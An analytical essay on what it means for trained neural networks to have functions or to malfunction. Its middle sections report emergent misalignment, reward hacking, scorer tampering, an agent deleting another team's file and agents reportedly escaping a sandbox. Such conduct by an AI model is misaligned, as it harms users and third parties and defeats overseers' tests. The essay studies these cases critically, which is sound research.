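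Suppose a programmer writes a program that reports, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks. A compiler turns the program into the weights of a neural network and assigns the averaging to an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions in the text. Now suppose another team trains a network on the same task, and gradient descent happens to produce exactly the same weights. Does the head have the same function in both networks?

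On the causal-role theory it does, because the two heads make the same contribution to the same capacity, and every ablation would have the same result in both.

If functions depend on designers' beliefs, only the compiled head has a function at first. The programmer believed that something in the network would average the marks, and could justify this by pointing to the program and the compiler. Nobody had such a belief about the trained head. But this difference may disappear if a researcher analyzes the trained network and publishes what the head does. People will then have justified beliefs about it too, and by Vermaas's result about components, they can ascribe the averaging role from the structure alone.

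However, the structure doesn't always reveal what the programmer wrote. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the original programs from compiled weights. It reproduced just over 30 percent of them exactly, and more than 70 percent of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. A program that is equivalent but not identical may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the parts contribute, but it doesn't show what the programmer had in mind.

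Garson's theory can give the opposite answer to the one based on beliefs. If gradient descent selects mechanisms, the trained head has a function because it outlasted something else, while a compiled head that the programmer got right on the first attempt has none. Garson accepts that selection by people can create functions, so the compiled head would have one if the programmer had tried two versions and kept the better one. It seems odd that a part's function should depend on there having been a rejected version. Millikan's derived functions avoid this result. The compiler and the training program both exist to produce working parts, so both heads get a function from the process that made them.

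Under the traditional theory, which requires copying, neither head would have a direct function on its first day. If people then copied both files because the averaging worked, the heads in the later copies would have the same function, however the original heads came about.

These disagreements don't matter to someone who wants to predict or repair the networks, because the same change to the weights has the same effect in both. They do matter if the head does something unwanted. Suppose the programmer mistakenly made the compiled head leave the first letter out of its average. The trained head has identical weights, so it leaves the letter out too. Only the compiled head fails to do what someone meant it to do, because nobody meant the trained head to do anything in particular.

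## Judging when a trained network has failed

It is easier to say that a whole trained network has failed than that one of its parts has, such as the attention head that leaves out the first letter, because people do want something from the whole network. But they have to turn what they want into an objective that a training program can measure, and a network may score well on that objective without doing what they wanted.

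### What people wanted and what training rewarded

In 2016 OpenAI trained a network to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the objective rewarded points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The network steered the boat in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished a race, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. The network did excellently by the objective it was given, so the mistake was the researchers' choice to reward points.

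A network can also fail when its training objective matches what people wanted. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported that they had trained a network to play a game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so running right earned as much reward as going for the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

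Fixing the boat requires a new objective, while fixing the coin player requires training levels with the coin in different places. Saying only that the network "failed" doesn't identify which repair to try.

Engineers judge a system against a specification, which states in advance what the system must do. They can't use a network's own behavior as the standard, because every network does exactly what its weights and input determine. Developers' behavior documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are partial specifications, but nobody has written an exact specification for most of what a chatbot does.

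### Why a copy of a program can't break

Ordinary software usually has a specification, but it is still hard to say what would count as a malfunction in it. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artifact can go wrong. An artifact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a model of kitchen range that cooked food well but scorched the floor because the manufacturer had left out a heat shield.

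The word "avoidable" matters in this definition. Floridi and colleagues don't call a gasoline car's pollution a misfunction as long as no comparable car does the same job without polluting. They expect that judgment to change as cleaner cars become available at a similar price.

They then argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. A copy doesn't wear out, and if a damaged disk corrupts it, the fault is in the disk. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds flawlessly, so none is worse than the others or falls short of its type. The error is in the design. A single copy can't misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008, for example, an update to the online game EVE Online stopped thousands of computers from starting up because every copy of the update used the same file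 name as a file that Windows needs.

A program considered as a type can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that another program with the same function could avoid. Even then, Floridi and colleagues attribute the misfunction to an error in design or specification and conclude that the software is not to blame.

A trained network's weights are a file that can be copied exactly. If one hospital's copy of a tumor-detection network misses a tumor, every other copy would miss it on the same scan, so the hospital can't fix the problem by asking for a fresh copy. Chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so two copies may give different answers, but the probabilities are the same.

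The last step, tracing the failure to a design error, is harder to apply to a trained network. In the multiplication example, somebody typed a plus sign, and anyone who reads the program can find it and change it. If a network trained to multiply gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, it contains no equivalent symbol to correct. Floridi and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, one should judge a copy of the faulty program as an adder, because it was written to add. By the same reasoning, the network perfectly computes some other function that agrees with multiplication 98 times in 100. Every network would automatically meet that standard, so it is no use to somebody who needs correct products. A buyer who complains is faulting the type, and has to appeal to what the maker promised.

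### Whether a network can be correct

In 2023 the philosophers Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe argued that networks differ from programs more deeply than this. A programmer writes code to satisfy a specification, so the code either implements it correctly or doesn't. In deep learning, the code people write doesn't specify how to recognize, say, a pedestrian. The trained model's behavior depends much more on the examples people collected and cleaned. Angius and Plebe call this work "curing" the data, in contrast to coding, and illustrate it with self-driving vehicles.

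On theories that tie functions to intentions, something implements a specification only if somebody intended its structure to carry out the specified function. Angius and Plebe conclude that a trained model isn't an implementation under any available definition of that kind. People therefore can't call the model correct or incorrect, and can only judge it by testing how well its outputs hold up.

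This describes the pedestrian case well. No one can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian, so a company tests its model on labeled images and reports how often it is right. But the argument claims both that nobody arranged the weights to carry out the function and that nobody can state the function exactly. The first claim is true of every trained network, while the second is often false. The network that learned addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can check whether it is correct by running all of them and comparing the outputs with the right answers.

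Angius and Plebe could reply that this shows only that the network agrees with the specification, not that it implements it. They may be right, but a person who relies on the network's answers needs only the agreement.

### Networks that advise aircraft

Most useful networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. People can still prove some things about small networks, such as those proposed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system repeatedly tells an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or that there is no conflict. It was designed to look up this advice in tables, but the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement, 45 neural networks that approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes.

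These networks come with exact standards. They are supposed to reproduce the advice in the tables, and researchers also wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

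Verifying a property means proving that it holds for every input in some range. For example, suppose a network with a single neuron takes an input x from 0 to 1, and outputs 2x − 1 if that is positive and 0 if it isn't. Two short calculations prove that the output never exceeds 1. The output is 0 for every x up to 0.5, and from there it rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Together these calculations cover every possible input, whereas testing a thousand values of x would leave infinitely many untried.

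Each neuron in the aircraft networks likewise either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged. Within a region of inputs where the same neurons pass on their sums, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard method can find its largest and smallest values. *Traversing the Local Polytopes* presents a program that works through these regions one at a time. A network with 300 neurons has far more than two regions, and verification gets slow as networks grow because there are more regions to check.

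Such tools have proved some of the ten properties for some of the networks and found inputs that violate others. When a tool finds a violation, the network is clearly wrong, since it gives advice that a written requirement forbids. Angius and Plebe's claim that a model can be judged only by experiment is too strong, because people have proved properties of these networks even though nobody chose their weights.

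Most of these proofs, however, concern a single piece of advice, whereas safety depends on whether the aircraft collide after a whole series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed entire encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions in the system's favor, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, but still found the early prototype unsafe. A network can therefore satisfy the properties on a list and still fail to prevent collisions.

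Proofs about whole encounters can also succeed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two systems its researchers built as stand-ins for the real ones. Even then, the network in the proof may differ slightly from the one in the aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers may treat numbers as exact while the running network rounds them, and that the property people train for may not be quite the one they verify.

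Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, which had 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network in one standard format and a specification in another. The stated aim of the 2026 round, held in Lisbon, was to compare how fast the tools are and how well they cope with larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

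Faster tools will extend verification to bigger networks, but they won't supply the specification, which is harder to get for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Nobody knows how to write "gives sound advice about a divorce" as a range of permitted outputs for each range of inputs. People can verify narrower properties, and for the rest they depend on tests, as Angius and Plebe say.

### Emergent misalignment

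In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that no test of the training task would have caught. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training a model on a narrow harmful behavior makes it harmful more broadly.

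The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions, but that the team had picked those eight afterwards because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions the team had chosen beforehand, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the change spread, and it is still alarming for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

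The fault could have been in the objective, the data or the network. The objective was the usual one, predicting the next token in the sample answers, and by that measure the training worked. The same objective also produces harmless models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code with requests explaining that it was for teaching.

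The second comparison suggests that the trouble came from what the data implied about the assistant. An assistant is malicious if it hides a security hole from a trusting user, but helpful if it writes the same hole for a class on security. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reused Betley and colleagues' code and changed only the instructions around it. On one of OpenAI's smaller models, such an instruction cut misaligned answers from about 20 percent to about 3 percent, according to Schreiber and Goldstein.

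The data can't be the whole explanation, though, because different networks respond differently to the same data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 models whose weights are public. Only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. A version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described a murder.

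How long training lasts also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 percent of the task performance.

The network's training before fine-tuning also seems to contribute. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened a pattern that was already there, which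 would explain how such narrow training could have such broad effects.

The fault therefore does not lie in any one place. A developer who wants to prevent the harm can change the wording of the requests, the length of training or the model, much as an engineer can stop a bridge from swaying by changing its stiffness, weight or shape. In Floridi and colleagues' terms, the model misfunctions, because it does the narrow job it was trained for but also has a harmful side effect. That side effect was avoidable, since the same model can learn most of the job without it.

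Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) continued training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and could still bring out malicious answers with questions that resembled the original coding tasks. They also tried mixing harmless conversations into the training data from the start. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when it was told to put its answer into a template that looked like code. Even the version with the teaching explanation, which had seemed harmless, gave misaligned answers when a question repeated cues from its training.

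These results are a warning about tests in general. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have declared the model repaired.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published test results for 20 models working as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools. One measure in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

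Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Floridi and colleagues would call this a misfunction, because the agent did free up the space. An agent that rigs the score, by contrast, hasn't done the job.

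The range is evidence that trained networks don't inevitably cheat. If one model hardly ever cheats on these tasks, cheating on them is avoidable, and a model that cheats in most runs falls short of a standard that others meet. Developers can evidently reduce cheating. The newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 14.1 percent in version 5 to 4.1 percent in version 5.5.

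The figures don't show what the developers did or how much of the improvement they could have predicted. The models differ in size, data and training. The margins of error are also large. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be as low as 1.2 percent or as high as 7.8 percent, so the exact order near the top means little, but margins of error can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat them.

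A rate also holds only for the conditions of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Many copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A company that picked a model for its low cheating rate and then ran a hundred copies as a team might see a very different rate.

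Somebody also has to decide what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. This definition makes the judgment easier to check, and it leaves the people who set the task responsible for writing the rules.

The results show that developers have considerable control over how often a kind of behavior occurs, but much less over any particular run. Manufacturers in other industries have similar control. A light bulb manufacturer can't predict which bulb will burn out first, but it knows the failure rate and can lower it. The comparison overstates AI developers' control a little, because a bulb isn't affected by the bulbs next to it.

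### Whether training gives a model the intended drives

In the fourth chapter of their book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards behavior, and that many different drives would produce the same rewarded behavior. They conclude that a model's drives will probably differ from the intended ones, and that the difference will show once the model has new options. As an analogy, they point out that natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy.

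Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in November 2025 with the essay "Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom". They founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that the pair's theory makes hardly any testable predictions.

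For Yudkowsky and Soares, emergent misalignment provides some of the evidence that the sucralose story can't. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began praising Nazis. An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view even better. Jose and Stastny trained a model on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. To try to prevent the misalignment, they first trained another copy on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as acceptable. When questioned, that copy spoke favorably of cheating, as they had hoped. But after the same training on the coding problems, it was more misaligned than the first, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36.

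The same experiment also supports the other side. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it cheated just as much but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another group, using different models, found no measurable benefit from such instructions. A model may learn surprising things from its training, but they aren't arbitrary, and researchers can discover what they depend on.

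The low cheating rates suggest that developers can get close to what they train for, at least in the situations they test. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a model with the wrong drives might behave well in tests, and Dubiński and colleagues did build models that passed ordinary tests and failed others. But if Yudkowsky and Soares always count bad behavior as evidence for their theory and never count good behavior as evidence against it, then Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint is justified. I think the evidence supports a weaker claim than the book's: training often gives a model tendencies that nobody asked for and that ordinary tests may miss. It doesn't show that the intended tendencies are out of reach.

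### Whether "grown" excuses the maker

Floridi and colleagues trace every fault in a program to its designers, never to the program. Their argument would weigh against a company's claim that nobody is responsible for what a network does because nobody wrote its weights. The developer still chose the data, the objective, the tests and the release date.

Calling a network "grown" does answer the accusation that its developer should have found the fault by reading the weights, since nobody can yet do that reliably. But this gives developers more reason to test the network's behavior, and a developer whose model cheats in most runs of a public test can hardly claim that the problem was impossible to find. That claim is more plausible for the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues produced, at least until they published. Since then, developers who fine-tune a model on doubtful data have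 known what kind of question to test it with.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has collected dozens of analogies for AI, warns that unexamined analogies can lead to bad law and policy. In one news report, for example, Faisal writes that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 "escaped their offline sandbox" and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The word "escaped" suggests an animal breaking through a fence, and draws attention away from the people who built the sandbox, started some 1,200 agents and were supposed to be watching them. Calling a model a "tool" can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that whoever was using it must be to blame.

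The law doesn't generally excuse people for harm caused by things that grow, even if nobody designed them. In England, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they took every care, because they chose to keep a dangerous animal. The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products exempted unprocessed farm produce unless a member state chose to include it, but the Union abolished that exemption in 1999, after the mad cow disease crisis.

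The directive's replacement, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability under it if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. To use this defense, a company would have to show more than that no one understands how its network works, because some defects can be discovered without that understanding. Gray Swan, for example, did not explain any weights when it measured how often models cheat.

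## Testing the step from "grown" to natural-science methods

A measured cheating rate leaves open what happens inside a model when it cheats. Some researchers who want to find out say they have to study networks the way biologists study animals, because networks are grown. They seldom write out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody designed the mechanism inside a trained network.
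2. So no blueprint of the mechanism exists.
3. So anyone who wants to know the mechanism has to discover it.
4. So the right methods for studying networks are those of natural science, which explain an existing thing through observation, experiment and theory.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay published in The Transmitter by June 2026, comes close to stating all of this. It urges neuroscientists to use language models to learn about the brain. A model's internal strategies largely emerge during training, and neuroscientists did not design them and often don't know what they are. The essay concludes that such a model is more like a mouse or a fruit fly than like a traditional computational model, whose mechanisms researchers specify. Neuroscientists must therefore discover what the model computes before they can use it to learn about cognition.

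The premise that nobody designed the mechanism is true of nearly everything that training determines, but the premise that there is no blueprint is only partly true. A blueprint usually shows how the parts fit together and labels what each one is for. The file of weights gives the arrangement more exactly than any drawing of a bridge does, so a network lacks only the labels. Researchers can add those later, as Nanda and colleagues did for the network that does clock arithmetic.

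If a network's parts have no labels, anyone who wants to know what they contribute has to investigate. But many people don't need to know. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, distinguish being able to explain a phenomenon with a theory from being able to achieve a practical aim with an artifact. A hospital needs only the practical ability to use its tumor network well.

The last step is the weakest, because natural scientists aren't the only people who discover how things work. Mechanics do it with unfamiliar engines, and programmers do it when they debug other people's code. If their observing and experimenting counts as natural science, the conclusion is true, but it is equally true of engines and ordinary software, so "grown" adds nothing to the argument. If the conclusion means the particular techniques that biologists use on animals, somebody has to show that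 those techniques work on networks.

### Experiments on programs that people wrote

Researchers were studying designed machines by experiment long before anyone spoke of growing them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made this the theme of their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They call the programmed machine "the organism we study" and treat every new machine or program as an experiment, which researchers learn from by watching it run and analyzing what it does. They compare their field with astronomy, economics and geology, which don't fit the usual picture of a laboratory science either.

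People had written these programs line by line. One example is a program that proves theorems. The number of possible lines of proof multiplies with every step, and the programmers hope their program will avoid searching them all. They know every instruction in it, but they still have to run it to see whether it does.

Newell and Simon also point out that because people designed the theorem prover, researchers can open it up and relate its structure to its behavior. A few runs and a look at the program reveal the flaw, so they don't have to build a hundred copies and collect statistics. Researchers can open a trained network too, but looking at its weights doesn't reveal the flaw. Schreiber and Goldstein had to fine-tune 12 models to learn which would become malicious after training on insecure code. Researchers therefore need experiments to understand both programs and networks, but they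 usually need more for networks.

### Neuroscience methods on a game console's processor

It is hard to tell whether neuroscientists' techniques reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the techniques on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. A small team designed it over a few years. The Apple I computer used the chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version.

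Even with this chip, a group called Visual6502 had to work out the structure from the object itself. They removed the casing of several chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections between the 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring map, so they could record and alter every transistor.

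They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of the chip. For the ablations, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Altering any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and altering any of 1,560 others stopped all the games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

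The ablations correctly identified what each game needed, but they gave a misleading idea of what the parts do. Each transistor belongs to some simple unit, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, and none is specialized for a game. A neuroscientist who found a patch of brain that only one behavior required might call it the center for that behavior, and the same reasoning would imply that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain circuit while starting up, breaking that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong, though it would also stop a fourth game that used the same circuit.

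Other techniques misled in other ways. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose switching was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them is directly involved in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method, which reduces all the activity to a few patterns, correctly identified the chip's clock signal, but this explains very little about how the chip computes.

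Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so they blame the methods. They think the ablations would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out. A theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages with their addition network. A chatbot is more like the game console in these respects. A part of it isn't necessarily for writing cover letters just because switching that part off stops the chatbot from writing them.

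Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from processors to brains and call their use of the methods naive, so their study doesn't prove that the same techniques fail on trained networks. It still undermines the last step of the argument, because it shows that needing to discover a mechanism doesn't by itself make neuroscientists' techniques the right ones.

Biologists have taken the warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective* suggests that research on how single cells regulate their genes may be in a similar position, with many findings but few satisfying explanations. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their common tools are effective, and recommends testing them on artificial networks.

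### A biologist who wanted engineers' methods

Jonas and Kording took their idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but they seemed to understand it less as they collected more facts. To find out what was wrong with their approach, Lazebnik imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio.

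The imaginary biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. A graduate student then discovers that some radios play without it but need a graphite object. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

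This kind of research can fix the radio if a part has visibly burned out, but probably not if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. This is a problem for repairing trained networks, which consist almost entirely of adjustable parts. A badly set weight looks like any other number, and the fault may lie in a slight mismatch among millions of weights.

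Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt something like engineers' formal language. Anyone trained in electronics can read a circuit diagram, calculate what the circuit will do, and recognize a familiar unit, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Some biologists objected that a cell is too complex for this. Lazebnik replied that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one, and that engineers design whole aircraft on computers. Others felt that cells are fundamentally different from machines, and Lazebnik compared these biologists to the chemists of two centuries earlier, who believed only living things could produce organic chemicals until one of them made urea from inorganic materials.

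So people who study a manufactured product have been looking to biology for methods, and at least one biologist has been looking to engineering for them. Both would be making a mistake if a thing's origin determined how to study it.

However, Lazebnik's remedy would help less with networks than with cells. A network is a calculation, so it already has an exact quantitative description, and anyone with the file can compute its output for a given input. Researchers lack a description in units larger than a weight and smaller than the whole network, comparable to the amplifier in a radio, which engineers can find because other engineers put it there.

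### Ignorance of the mechanism, and what origin adds

The Russian radio had designers and once had a circuit diagram, but the diagram was lost, which Lazebnik gives as part of the reason the radio is still broken. Anyone who wanted to know how it worked would have had to work that out from the radio itself, much as the Visual6502 group did with their chip. In both cases, people had to discover the mechanism because they didn't know it, even though somebody had designed it.

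The two networks with identical weights, one compiled from a program and the other trained, are a clearer example. A stranger who receives both files without the program has the same work to do on each. If the programmer then hands over the program, most of the work on both networks is done, because the same explanation of what the parts contribute applies to both. The stranger now knows more about the trained network, though its origin hasn't changed.

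Origin still affects how hard the discovery is likely to be. Engineers usually divide a machine into units they can build and test separately. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) explains how much this helps an investigator, who can treat each unit as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what is inside. It also warns against assuming that nature is organized this way.

Herbert Simon argued that evolution would hardly ever produce a complex organism unless simpler, self-sufficient forms came first and became its components. In his parable, a watchmaker who first puts together stable sub-assemblies is far more likely to finish a watch than one who adds the pieces one at a time. Even if Simon is right about organisms, his argument gives little reason to expect separable parts in a trained network, because training adjusts the weights together and doesn't assemble finished pieces.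 A network may still contain fairly separate parts, as the addition network did with its frequencies, but an investigator has to test for them.

An undesigned mechanism also has no documentation to recover. The owner of a radio might find its circuit diagram or ask the manufacturer for it. The developers of a network can look up how they trained it, but not how the resulting mechanism works.

Finally, an undesigned mechanism has no intended division into parts. Jonas and Kording could recognize a "Donkey Kong transistor" as a mistake because they knew which circuits the engineers had meant to build. Researchers who divide a network into circuits have no intended design to check against, so if two teams divide it differently, they have to compare how well each division explains and predicts what the network does.

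These are good reasons not to rely on assumptions that work for radios. Such assumptions failed badly for Thompson's evolved chip, whose wiring didn't show which cells mattered. But these reasons don't favor biologists' techniques, because removing one part at a time is informative only if the parts are separable, as they are in a radio.

### Studying machines as biologists study animals

The best-known case for a biological approach to AI hardly depends on whether networks are grown. In *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and 21 colleagues from fields including computer science, economics and anthropology call for a science that treats intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts" but as actors with their own patterns of behavior. They model it on ethology, the study of animal behavior.

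Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons: algorithms are everywhere, they and their surroundings are often too complex to analyze mathematically, and their effects on people are hard to foresee. They mention that simple training code can produce a model that even its makers find hard to interpret. But they use "AI agents" for simple algorithms as well as complex ones, and their examples include early trading programs that followed simple rules for buying and selling. They also ask whether competitors' pricing algorithms collude to keep prices high, a question that would be just as urgent if somebody had written every line of the algorithms by hand.

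The proposal takes its plan from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who distinguished four kinds of question about a behavior. For a bird's song, a biologist can ask what mechanism produces it, how the young bird acquires it, what use it is, and how it evolved. The questions transfer fairly well to a chatbot that flatters its users. An investigator can ask what activity inside the model produces the flattery, which stage of training introduced it, whether users come back for it, and what the developers carried over from earlier models. The transfer isn't perfect, because the developers can say what they carried over, so investigators don't have to infer that history as biologists do for a bird's song.

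Rahwan and colleagues also think that engineers ask too few questions. The people who build a driverless car test whether it works in bad weather, but the public may want to know how it divides risk between passengers and pedestrians. Computer scientists, unlike behavioral scientists, rarely have formal training in sampling or in designing experiments on behavior. Quanta Magazine (2019) compares the new kind of researcher to a field biologist who watches birds flock from the outside. Outsiders often have to work this way because companies keep their code and data secret.

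This is a convincing case for observing what AI systems do when people use them, but a much weaker one for using biologists' techniques to study the inside of a network. The microprocessor study found those techniques inadequate for understanding the inside of a processor.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tries to connect the two. It recommends learning from neuroethology, the study of the brain mechanisms behind animals' natural behavior. Researchers might first record what models ordinarily do, such as which kinds of false statement users encounter most often, and then look for the mechanisms. That should keep them from explaining behavior that matters to nobody. But Jonas and Kording had difficulty partly because the natural behavior they studied, playing whole games, involves many operations at once. They wanted tasks that isolate one operation. Observing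 natural behavior is a good way to decide what to explain, but researchers may need narrower tasks to explain it.

### Whether a network can be a model organism

A model organism is a species that biologists study closely to learn about others, as they study fruit flies to learn about people. *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019) applies the idea to networks. Researchers train a network on a task like one an animal performs, work out how the network does it, and use the answer as a hypothesis about the animal's brain.

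In a November 2026 essay for The Transmitter, *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems*, Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objected to calling neural networks model organisms. Coutanche accepts using networks to study the brain, but thinks that grouping them with mice, fruit flies and monkeys could distort funding priorities and disregards how much a shared evolutionary history explains.

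When several species have the same trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, scientists call the trait "conserved", as the Picower Institute at MIT explains. Nerve cells, for example, have signaled to one another by releasing chemicals for hundreds of millions of years, so a researcher who discovers how this works in a fly has some reason to expect the same in a person. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* recommends choosing species for comparison partly by their evolutionary history, because such comparisons can reveal which circuits are conserved. A language model and a person have no common ancestor, so a researcher who finds a mechanism in the model has much less reason to expect it in the person.

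The essay in favor of model organisms gives an example of how a model's success at predicting brain activity can be mistaken for evidence that the two work alike. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in a part of the brain that processes the sounds of speech. They do this using word length rather than anything to do with hearing, since words with more letters also tend to have more sounds. When the researchers located the model's information about word length and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict the activity.

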